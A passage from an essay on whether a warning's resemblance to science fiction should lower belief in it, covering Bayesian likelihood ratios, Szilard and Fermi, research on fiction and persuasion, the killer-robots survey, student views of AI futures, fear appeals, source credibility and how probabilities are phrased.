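Alexander accepts Yudkowsky's three circumstances but doubts that they help much. He objects in Astral Codex Ten that they cover the rare situations in which somebody gives you clear facts that contradict your intuition. A person thinking alone has to decide whether to look for such facts.

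Alexander had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, mainly because it was absurd, and a reader asked whether that was fair. He answered that every argument eventually relies on judging something absurd. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that Saudi Arabia cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he then checked Saudi building costs, he would still be assuming that the country has no secret construction technology.

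He thinks writers can usually stop justifying a claim at the first assumption their readers share. That rule fails when the readers disagree. As a young man he looked for rebuttals of a book on extrasensory perception and found only sceptics who called it absurd, which gave him nothing to weigh against the book's studies. Similarly, people who take warnings about AI seriously will learn nothing from hearing that the warnings are ridiculous.

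For someone thinking alone, Alexander offers what he calls "parts of a mediocre answer". One is to keep a record of predictions. If you give events a 1 percent chance and a third of them happen, you are dismissing claims too soon. He also suggests reconsidering when someone you trust asks you to, and occasionally investigating something you feel sure about. He also recommends asking why you are considering the claim at all. Neom deserved a second look only because the Saudi government was backing it, so he needed to explain why a government would spend $500 billion on an absurd project. He thought a megalomaniac king and frightened advisers explained it well enough. He admits that this comes close to arguing from the other side's motives, a method he distrusts.

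### What a resemblance to a film is worth

Asking where a claim came from is especially useful when the claim sounds like a film. Bayes' rule shows how much the resemblance should matter. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false:

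odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

In an invented pool of 1,000 strange warnings, 20 are true and 980 are false. A listener who knows nothing else about a warning should give it a 2 percent probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 49. The listener then learns that the warning resembles a film plot. The table gives three possibilities, also with invented numbers.

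| True warnings that resemble a film | False warnings that resemble a film | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a film-like warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 1 | 2% |
| 8 of 20 | 784 of 980 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 10 of 20 | 245 of 980 | 2 | 3.9% |

A warning's resemblance to a film counts against it only if false warnings resemble films more often than true ones do. If both resemble films equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the resemblance doesn't change the probability that the warning is true. In that case, if 98 percent of all warnings are false, then 98 percent of film-like warnings are false, and so are 98 percent of the others. The resemblance can look damning to someone who considers only the film-like warnings.

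One argument for a ratio near 1 is that screenwriters choose plots for drama. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct because it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Bostrom thought such an ending might be much more probable than one in which heroes defeat an army of robots. If writers choose plots without regard to what is likely, the existence of a film is little evidence about whether the danger is real. But the same argument is a reason to doubt a warning's dramatic details. Writers need a long, evenly matched war against robots to make the story exciting, but a real catastrophe need not include one, so its presence in a warning should lower a listener's confidence.

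A sceptic can reply that the warning may have come from a film. Yudkowsky's essay supports this reply, although he was criticising people who bring up films in discussions of AI. He argues that when a question has a huge number of possible answers, most of the work is finding one worth considering. He estimates that it would take about 98 bits of evidence, each doubling the odds, just to make it worth asking whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*. Someone who starts from the film has skipped that work. If many false warnings begin this way and few true ones do, a warning's origin in a film is evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

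Szilard's case shows that an idea's resemblance to fiction can be misleading about where the idea came from. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Wells placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, within months of the real date. Szilard said he regarded the book only as fiction and that it did not make him wonder whether such things could happen. His idea of a chain reaction came from thinking about neutrons. The novel influenced him later. It had shown him what a chain reaction could lead to, so he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

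Wells had also borrowed from the scientists. A passage quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* lists Rutherford and Soddy among those already considering the problem. When novelists draw on scientists' work, true warnings will resemble fiction too, which raises the likelihood ratio again.

The ratio therefore depends on how people in a given field arrive at their warnings, and no general rule gives it. Once a listener knows how a particular person reached a conclusion and can judge the reasoning, the conclusion's resemblance to science fiction adds almost no evidence.

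Good evidence can easily outweigh a warning's resemblance to films. Suppose that independent reviewers endorse half of all true warnings and 1 percent of false ones, and do not judge by that resemblance. Their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 50, so it would raise the probability that a warning is true from 2 percent to about 51 percent. If the resemblance had already halved the odds, lowering the probability to about 1 percent, the endorsement would raise it to about 34 percent. The endorsement is strong evidence because the reviewers rarely give it to false warnings. Thorstad found that the UFO reports lacked evidence of this kind.

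### Acting on a claim that is probably false

Isidor Rabi, a colleague of both men, eventually brought Szilard's idea to Enrico Fermi, one of the leading physicists of the time. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Fermi's first reply was "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him, he put it at 10 percent. Rabi objected to calling that remote, but he could have accepted Fermi's number and still disagreed with him about what to do.

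Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A precaution is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a warning that sounds like a science-fiction film has a 1 percent chance of being true, and the disaster would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million. A precaution that halves the chance of disaster saves $50 million on average, so a listener who is 99 percent sure that the warning is false still has good reason to pay $5 million for the precaution, but not $80 million.

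One objection is that this reasoning seems to justify giving in to any threat that is large enough. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. However small a chance you give this, he can name a number of victims so large that the expected loss is greater than the value of your wallet. Alexander writes that he has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, nor met anyone who acts on it, and he approves of people's refusal to take it seriously.

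Some philosophers answer that the probability should fall as the threat grows, since the stranger can name a larger number just as easily. But it is hard to say why it should fall fast enough to offset the larger threat. Another answer is that a different stranger might kill just as many people if you did hand over the wallet, and you have no more reason to believe one story than the other.

In practice, a listener can refuse to calculate with a probability that has no evidence behind it. This rule excludes the mugger's claim but not the odds of an asteroid impact, which astronomers can estimate by counting asteroids and craters. The rule is harder to apply when there is no record of similar events to count and informed people give very different numbers. Fermi's 10 percent was one such number. The best first precaution in these cases is often to gather better evidence. When Szilard learned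 in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he wanted to know whether splitting released neutrons. He and the physicist Walter Zinn tested this within two months and found that it did.

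## What fiction does to belief about real dangers

A listener who discounts a warning because it resembles a film has to keep what comes from fiction apart from what comes from fact. Psychologists have tested whether people do this by labelling the same story as fact or fiction, and readers have mostly believed it about as much under either label. But researchers have mainly studied people enjoying a story, who are in a different position from people who hear a warning and think of a film, so the results may not mean that films make real warnings easier to believe.

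### The same story as fact and as fiction

Strange and Leung (1999), in *How anecdotal accounts in news and in fiction can influence judgments*, studied 95 people, some of whom read about a teenager who was planning to drop out of high school. One version focused on the problems of his inner-city school, and the other on his own emotions and motivation. Some people read the story as news and others as fiction. In both cases, it influenced what they thought caused students to drop out across the United States, what they thought would help, and how urgently they wanted policymakers to deal with education and health care. Readers generalised from the one boy more readily when the story reminded them of something from their own lives or from the media.

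In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) tested whether labeling a story as fiction changes its effect on beliefs about a real danger. In the story, "Murder at the Mall", which they adapted from a nonfiction bestseller by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They told some students that it came from an Ohio newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. They then asked how often someone in the United States is stabbed to death, and how likely such a death was at an Ohio mall, with answers from once every 50 years to once a week. In three experiments, the label made no significant difference to these estimates. In the third, they also presented the story to some students as a doctor's dream from a conference on dreams, and it influenced them about as much as the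 newspaper version did.

About a third of the students in these three experiments got the label wrong or did not know it, which weakens the results. Green and Brock fixed this in a fourth experiment by making students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading, but they also changed the story. The new story was about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an iceberg, who each resist the urge to kill the other. The questions afterwards were about loyalty and friendship.

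| Experiment | Students who read the story | Got the label wrong or did not know it | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 32 | Violence, psychiatric patients, justice |
| 2 | 69 | 25 | The same |
| 3 | 274 | 91 | The same |
| 4 | 165 | 11 | Loyalty and friendship |

Whichever label they saw, students who read the story about the boy and his dog agreed more with its values than students who had not read it (4.75 against 4.50 on a seven-point scale). But people may reasonably trust a novelist as much as a historian on friendship. They have more reason to trust a newspaper than a novelist on how often people die in shopping malls. Many of the students who answered that question did not know whether they had read a newspaper report or fiction.

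Among the students who did remember the label, its effect varied between experiments. In the first, those who knew they had read fiction thought violence more common than did those who knew they had read news (11.55 against 10.37 on an index combining the two questions). The label made no difference to these estimates in the other two experiments, but in the second, the newspaper readers agreed more with the story on two other subjects, the freedom of psychiatric patients and whether crime pays. Students did not consistently believe the story less when they knew it was fiction, although the groups were small enough that a modest effect could have been missed.

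Readers who got the label wrong usually took the fiction for fact. Green and Brock suggest that the vivid detail in a story resembles the detail in memories of real events. This fits Yudkowsky's observation that journalists recalled *Terminator* almost as if it had happened. Green and Brock also suggest that the students may simply have thought they were being asked whether the story seemed true. If people judge by plausibility in this way, they will mistake a story about a realistic murder for news much more easily than one about a war against robots.

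### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock explain the power of fiction by absorption, which they call transportation. Absorbed readers focus their attention, mental images and feelings on the story, so they temporarily lose touch with the room and with facts that contradict the plot. Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 questions, such as whether readers could easily picture the events and whether their minds had wandered.

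They propose that absorption changes beliefs in three ways. Absorbed readers raise fewer objections, because people tend to accept what they read at first and need effort to disbelieve it. The events also feel more like personal experience, which strongly affects attitudes. And readers grow fond of the characters, whose experiences and opinions then carry more weight.

The more absorbed half of the students did think violence was more common, by about one point on the index in each of the first three experiments. To see whether absorption makes readers less critical, Green and Brock asked students in the second experiment to go back and circle every "false note", anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. Absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, and the others circled more than ten. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard circled no more than anyone else.

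These are correlations, and people who already think the world is violent might become absorbed in a murder story more easily. A separate study of 50 students, who gave their opinions weeks before reading, found no sign of this. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock lowered absorption by asking some students to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old. Those students also agreed less with the story (4.65 against 4.86). This is the best evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs, but the effect was small and again concerned friendship.

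An outlandish plot may absorb people less. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at a reunion of his college fraternity, and those who were more absorbed also found the story more realistic. Realism may help people become absorbed, or being absorbed may lead them to overlook what is unrealistic.

Absorption can explain why a film influences people while they watch it, but it gives little reason to expect the film to help a scientist who issues a similar warning a year later. A listener who thinks "That is from a film" is asking where the idea came from and is already looking for false notes. Green and Brock expected people to apply different standards to stories and to attempts at persuasion. They point out that people willingly suspend disbelief for a novelist but not for an advertiser they know is making false claims. A warning that asks for money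 or restraint is more like an advertisement than a novel.

Appel and Maleckar also distinguish between introducing a story to readers as fiction and introducing it as fake. Novelists don't claim that their events took place, so readers don't feel cheated that they are invented. Someone who calls a warning "science fiction" usually means that the person giving the warning is presenting an invention as fact, which is closer to calling it fake. The experiments with fiction labels therefore provide little evidence about how much damage that accusation does.

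### Beliefs two weeks later

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, found that beliefs picked up casually from a story grow stronger over time, whereas most theories of persuasion predict that they soon fade. At the University of Cologne, 58 people read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping, in which the characters mentioned 16 supposed facts. Half of these were false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story for comparison. Half of the participants rated statements about these facts straight after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later.

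The false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale among people who answered right after reading, and by 0.61 points among those who answered two weeks later. The first group was also less certain of its answers about the false claims than about the true ones, a difference that was largely absent in the second group. Because the two groups were different people, the experiment did not track how each person's belief changed over time.

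Appel and Richter think that readers are at first reluctant to believe a story's claims because they know it is fiction. Over time, they remember a claim but forget where they read it, and so lose their reason to doubt it. Earlier research partly supports this account: readers can usually identify a story as the source of a fact soon after reading it, but are less accurate a week later. If the account is right, reminding readers of the source should bring the doubt back. An editor who puts a picture of a *Terminator* robot above an article about AI may be giving readers that reminder just as they decide what to believe.

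Appel and Richter did not test this explanation, and another result they report casts some doubt on it. In 1994 Gibson and Zillmann found that descriptions of individual car-jackings distorted readers' beliefs about the crime more after a week than immediately. The examples were real, so readers had no fiction label to forget. People may simply remember vivid cases longer than the statistics that would correct them.

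A remark that a character makes in passing also differs from the plot of a film. Readers of the kidnapping story had little reason to stop and consider a line about exercise, but viewers of a film about a robot uprising know that the uprising is the invented part. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes a 2014 experiment by Rapp and others that comes closer to the case of the film. The researchers placed the same information in a fantastic story or an ordinary one, then quizzed people about the real world. People used what they had read in both, but they relied less on the fantastic story. Of the experiments with stories, this one gives the clearest sign that people discount what they associate with an unreal setting, though only partly.

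Appel and colleagues also tested a full-length science-fiction film. They showed 29 people *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his service robot, and 27 others a comedy about journalists and a man who says he is building a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what a humanlike robot is. People with a clearer idea felt that such robots were more relevant to their own lives, and people who felt this were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later. Only the first of these findings compares randomly assigned groups, so the others are weaker evidence of cause and effect. A warning about an unfamiliar danger has to make something strange familiar, as the film did, but the film's robot was friendly and nobody asked the viewers to believe in a threat.

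### The "killer robots" experiment

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have used a science-fiction association on purpose. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human making the decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a group of non-governmental organisations that launched publicly in 2013, wants a treaty to ban such weapons. Critics complained about the name. In Forbes, Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, of using "scare tactics" on a complex subject.

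Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, described a test of this complaint in a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. A survey of 1,000 Americans asked half of them about "killer robots" and the other half about "autonomous weapons". An earlier question varied the wording in a similar way. The answers hardly differed. Most people opposed the weapons and supported a ban under either name, and nearly 40 percent were strongly opposed. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so the survey rules out a large effect of the name but not a small one.

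One reader of the post had the opposite worry to McNeal's, that a comic-book name would make a serious subject easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both ideas, and that the name seemed to have little effect either way.

She and her colleague Kevin Young then published a fuller analysis, which they summarised for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They had given a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that films would be on their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the order of the questions nor the name had a significant effect on the public as a whole.

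People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others were. Opposition was even stronger when people answered the film questions first, but only among the most devoted viewers.

Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans oppose these weapons because of what the weapons would do. When asked to explain their views in their own words, few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* adds that opposition was most common among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the military, who don't need to rely on films to judge a weapon.

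The finding about devoted viewers needs more caution. Young and Carpenter varied the order of the questions, so the order probably did cause the extra opposition among these viewers, although they were a small part of the sample. But people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways, so their viewing may not explain the effect. Surveys have also found that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to other technologies, including artificial intelligence and gene editing.

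The experiment also doesn't show whether a science-fiction name makes a danger less believable. Respondents said whether they approved of a kind of weapon, and they could oppose it without forming any view about whether it would work or how soon armies would use it. The questions also presented the weapons as something that governments might really build. A name like "killer robots" might do more harm when listeners doubt that the thing can exist.

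For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and watched them work at major events. She had already reported on Duck of Minerva that, judging by her conversations with them, they had always meant the name "killer robots" mainly for the media, and that it seemed to have worked. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch published a piece on the campaign's website in 2014 called *Robocop Hits the Right Messages*. But reporters who liked the name also illustrated their articles with robots from the *Terminator* films, which opponents could cite as proof of scaremongering. A survey of the general public cannot measure how much the name hurt the campaign among diplomats and military officers, whose agreement a treaty would need.

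### Films about nuclear war and tyranny

About 100 million Americans watched the television film *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. It follows people in and around Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack. Surveys from around the time of the broadcast, including work by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, found at most modest changes in viewers' opinions on nuclear policy.

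The film's audience already knew that nuclear missiles existed and that the Soviet Union had aimed them at American cities. Many also had firm opinions about arms control. The film could make the aftermath easier to picture, but it had little new to tell them about whether such a war was possible. That makes it a poor guide to films about dangers that the audience considers fanciful, and a somewhat better one to whether vivid images alone change people's politics. (Researchers later studied the audience of the climate film *The Day After Tomorrow* in much the same way.)

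Dystopian fiction, such as *The Hunger Games*, shows ordinary people living under an oppressive government and often fighting it. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on how such stories affect political attitudes. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. There was no evidence that the stories reduced trust in politics or people's sense that they could influence it, although many people assume that dystopian fiction makes its audience cynical or resigned.

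In these experiments, fiction changed which responses to a danger people found acceptable. Asking people only how likely they thought a dictatorship was would not have revealed this. Someone who uses a dystopian story to build support for a treaty or a safety law may instead make the audience more willing to excuse violence.

### Films as shorthand

Interviews can show how people use films when they think about a real technology. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science or engineering. Thirty interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, and thirty in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had become popular. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected.

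Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. About a third named a film as shorthand and trusted the interviewer to fill in the rest. One described the worst future simply as "Like the Matrix!" Only eight said science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those had mentioned it. Some students who had never watched the films had picked up the plots through jokes, conversations and the internet. One had not seen *Terminator* but still felt influenced by it.

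The students had more trouble describing good futures. They hoped for better health care and less housework, and many described something like today's smart homes with more machines in them. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures. More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about, and some explained that films need conflict to hold an audience.

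Most of the students did not expect the disasters they could describe in detail. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Nearly everyone else thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it. They expected a milder form of the problem, such as people becoming too dependent on machines, and put the dramatic version 100 or 200 years away. This agrees with the finding that children can picture an improbable event clearly and still deny that it could happen.

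A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI. If many people react this way, a warning that resembles a film could backfire, but a handful of interviews is too few to establish how common the reaction is.

Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like film plots. The interviews make this plausible but don't test it. The students discussed films and the future in general, and nobody asked them whether they believed a particular warning from a named expert. Participants in the experiments described above weren't asked this either. The closest questions were about stabbings, which everyone knows are real, or about support for a ban on weapons.

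The students' response was subtler than dismissing the warning as absurd. Someone who accepts that machines may escape human control, but not for another 150 years, can consider the event highly probable and still see no reason to spend money on it now. The disagreement is about the date, so a speaker who argues only that the danger is possible tells such a listener something they already believe.

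The students interviewed after the arrival of ChatGPT relied less on films because they had used AI themselves. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Students in the first round had often assumed that AI would not make real art for the foreseeable future, but hardly anyone in the second round did. Their experience with AI led them to different views of the larger danger. Some thought the films looked less far-fetched now that a machine could hold a fluent conversation, while others felt that using AI had shown them how much the films exaggerate.

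## How wording, speaker and remedy affect belief in a warning

A speaker can choose how to word a warning, who delivers it and what remedy to propose, but not which films the audience has seen. Researchers have tested such choices in more than a thousand experiments, mostly on ordinary subjects such as smoking, vaccination and consumer products. Each choice makes a small difference on average, and a choice that helps in one experiment may hurt in another.

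O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. For each design choice, they calculated the average correlation (r) between the version of a message people received and how far it persuaded them, and estimated the range in which 95 percent of similar future results should fall. The table gives some of their figures. A positive r means the version named first was more persuasive.

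| Choice | Average r | Range for a new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence or less | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Presenting the remedy as effective or as less effective | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| Stating the conclusion or leaving it out | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| A strong threat or a weak one | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Naming the sources of information or not | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Statistics or a story | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
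| Forceful language or mild | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| Mentioning opposing arguments or not | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |

The typical correlation was about 0.10. If a message persuades half of its audience overall, that is roughly the difference between persuading 55 percent with the better version and 45 percent with the worse one. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range for a new experiment included zero, so the version that does better on average will sometimes do worse. Adding evidence was one of the two exceptions. (The other was a sales technique that briefly confuses the customer.)

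Forceful language made almost no difference on average, so a speaker probably loses little by leaving out words like "doomsday". *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) considers whether it helps to hint at a conclusion, as a speaker may be tempted to do when it sounds absurd. In the pooled experiments, messages that stated their conclusion did slightly better. One of these experiments compared AIDS announcements with and without advice to use condoms. That advice doesn't sound absurd, so stating a stranger conclusion might work less well.

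### Stating and answering an objection

A two-sided message makes the speaker's case and also mentions the audience's objection. Its effect depends on whether it answers that objection, and the table's average of zero combines messages that do with messages that don't.

In an earlier meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, speakers who answered an objection were more credible and more persuasive than speakers who never mentioned it. Those who raised an objection without answering it were less persuasive, but no less credible. In advertisements, admitting a weakness without answering it made the advertiser more credible but no more persuasive.

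One likely explanation is that people expect an advocate to hide awkward facts, so they trust one who brings them up. The engineer warning a town about its old dam might say, "You may be thinking that this dam has stood for ninety years. It has, but the steel inside it was made to last eighty." The residents learn that the engineer knows their objection and has an answer. If the engineer stopped after "ninety years", they would still trust the engineer but have a new reason to ignore the warning.

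Opening a warning with "This sounds like science fiction, but" probably helps only if the speaker then answers the objection. Continuing with "it is real" merely contradicts it. A listener who suspects that the idea came from a film needs to hear what evidence it came from, such as a count of impact craters or an experiment.

The opening could also suggest the objection to people who had not thought of it. This risk is small for warnings about AI, since most of the Budapest students brought up science fiction unprompted. It is larger for warnings about a slowing ocean current, which may not remind anyone of a film until the speaker mentions one.

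Most objections in this research were arguments about a policy or product, which a speaker can answer with facts. The reaction "that sounds like a film" may be closer to an impression than an argument, and a good answer might not remove it.

### Fear and a remedy

A fear appeal describes the harm that may come to people who do not follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Compared with milder messages or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29). At that size, a random person who received the fear appeal has about a 58 percent chance of being more in line with its advice than a random person who did not.

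Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better with an efficacy statement, which tells people that something can be done about the danger and that they can help do it. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Messages without one were weaker but did not backfire, although several theories held that fear appeals work only when they give people a sense of efficacy, because frightened people might otherwise protect themselves by refusing to listen. Fear appeals also had a larger effect when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than a repeated one, such as exercising (0.21).

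Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.35 when the message included a statement that the remedy works and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people that they were capable of carrying out the remedy made no clear difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). These figures mostly compare different experiments, which also differed in other ways. The only experiment that varied the two statements independently, with 40 people in each comparison, found the largest effect of fear when the message contained neither.

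There is little evidence that very strong fear backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared strong with moderate fear in the 21 samples that allowed it, and found a difference of −0.05 (95 percent confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), so strong fear could still do moderate harm or moderate good. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that once a message is moderately frightening, more fear adds nothing. Some samples did react badly. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts, smokers who received the frightening message were much less likely than the comparison group to do what it advised (d = −1.57), although there were only 52 of them.

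Sceptics object that researchers have rarely measured behaviour. *Threatening communication*, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports generally better attitudes and intentions after fear appeals. The only study among them that measured behaviour found no difference in tetanus vaccination rates. Albarracín, who worked on both large meta-analyses, advises against using fear alone. In the American Psychological Association's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she says teaching people the skills they need will usually work better.

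Others prefer to describe the benefits of acting rather than the harm of failing to act. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which describing the benefits worked better for disease prevention. In the larger set of 165 studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken used, on many subjects, the advantage was close to zero (r = 0.02).

About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. The 11 comparisons on environmental and social dangers had an average effect of 0.06, though Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for the same category. A person can quit smoking alone, but the remedy for a global danger such as an asteroid is usually a public policy. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, pooled experiments and found that evidence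 that a policy works increased support for it by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Warnings may also work differently when the danger is unfamiliar. In a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, a frightening message about marijuana hardly changed non-users' intentions (d = −0.05). A message about an invented drug changed intentions a great deal (d = 1.66), presumably because nobody had an opinion about it yet. But everyone already knew that drugs can be dangerous, so the new threat would not have seemed strange.

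### The speaker

*Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) found that differences between speakers explained about 9 percent of the variation in persuasion, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3. The average included only studies with statistically significant results, so the true figure is probably lower.

A speaker's credibility matters most when listeners have no opinion on the subject and cannot form one from the message itself, according to Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*. They pooled 54 data sets in which researchers measured opinions at least twice, on average about two weeks apart. Among such listeners, the effect of credibility faded quickly. A famous physicist who warns about an unfamiliar danger may therefore convince many people at first but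 few of them a month later, unless they have also learned some of the reasons. People who know the danger from films may already have an opinion, so the physicist's reputation would matter less from the start.

A 1975 experiment by Fukada, listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, varied both the speaker and the remedy in messages urging women to get tested for syphilis. The table gives the effect of a frightening message (d), with 76 women in each comparison.

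| Message | Less credible speaker | More credible speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Without an efficacy statement | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.31 | 0.89 |

The frightening message worked best when a credible speaker also offered a remedy. But experiments have had conflicting results on whether a credible speaker helps. In a 2008 experiment by de Hoog and colleagues, with only 30 people in each comparison, the less credible speaker did slightly better (0.41 against 0.25).

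*Fear Appeals* describes an experiment from the 1960s that comes closer to a warning of catastrophe. People heard a recorded interview in which a speaker argued for community fallout shelters and described the danger to the listeners' families. The researchers expected strong fear to work better for a credible speaker and mild fear to work better for one with little credibility. Only the first prediction held. But like the viewers of *The Day After*, these listeners already knew that nuclear war was possible.

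Apparent self-interest should matter too, but Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test this because most experiments included too little information about the speaker. In an older experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues (1966), a convicted criminal persuaded people when he argued for giving the courts more power, which would hurt him, but not when he argued for giving them less. People rarely argue against their own interests unless they believe what they are saying. Coxon appealed to the same reasoning when he mentioned the shares he had given up. A company's warnings about its own product are harder to judge, since they could drive customers away or advertise how powerful the product is.

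Telling people that scientists agree on a fact only slightly increases their own belief in it. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pools 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about the consensus considerably raised people's estimate of how much scientists agree (g = 0.55, on much the same scale as d), but raised their own belief in the fact by only 0.12.

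Worry and support for action may change even less. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), the message slightly increased belief and worry but did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis did not help. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) does find an increase in support. In the model it tests, learning of the consensus changes people's beliefs and worry, which then affect their support, so the effect on support should be small.

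Surprising agreement among experts can also lead a listener to think less of them. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues found in *Learning from and about scientists* that messages about the climate consensus affect how people see climate scientists as well as climate change. A speaker can honestly cite a consensus only where experts agree. They largely agree that humans are warming the climate, but not on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

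### Putting a small chance into words or numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed on the phrase.

Defining the words in advance only partly solves this problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10 percent. When David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed people sentences from its reports, many took such phrases to mean chances much closer to 50 percent, even with the definitions available. Putting the number next to the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

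Very small numbers are also hard to interpret. In 2001 Howard Kunreuther and colleagues told people about a chemical plant where the yearly chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People judged these risks about equally serious unless they also had detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers. The way a number is written can mislead people too. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people in 10,000 than when they read 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

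People are more likely to take a small risk seriously when it is stated over a longer period. In 1978 Paul Slovic and colleagues told some people the chance of dying on a single car trip (about 1 in 3.5 million) and others the chance over a lifetime of driving (about 1 in 100). About 10 percent of the first group said they would use seat belts more, compared with 39 percent of the second. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 comes to nearly 8 percent over 80 years. Both figures are accurate, but a speaker who compares two dangers should use the same period for each.

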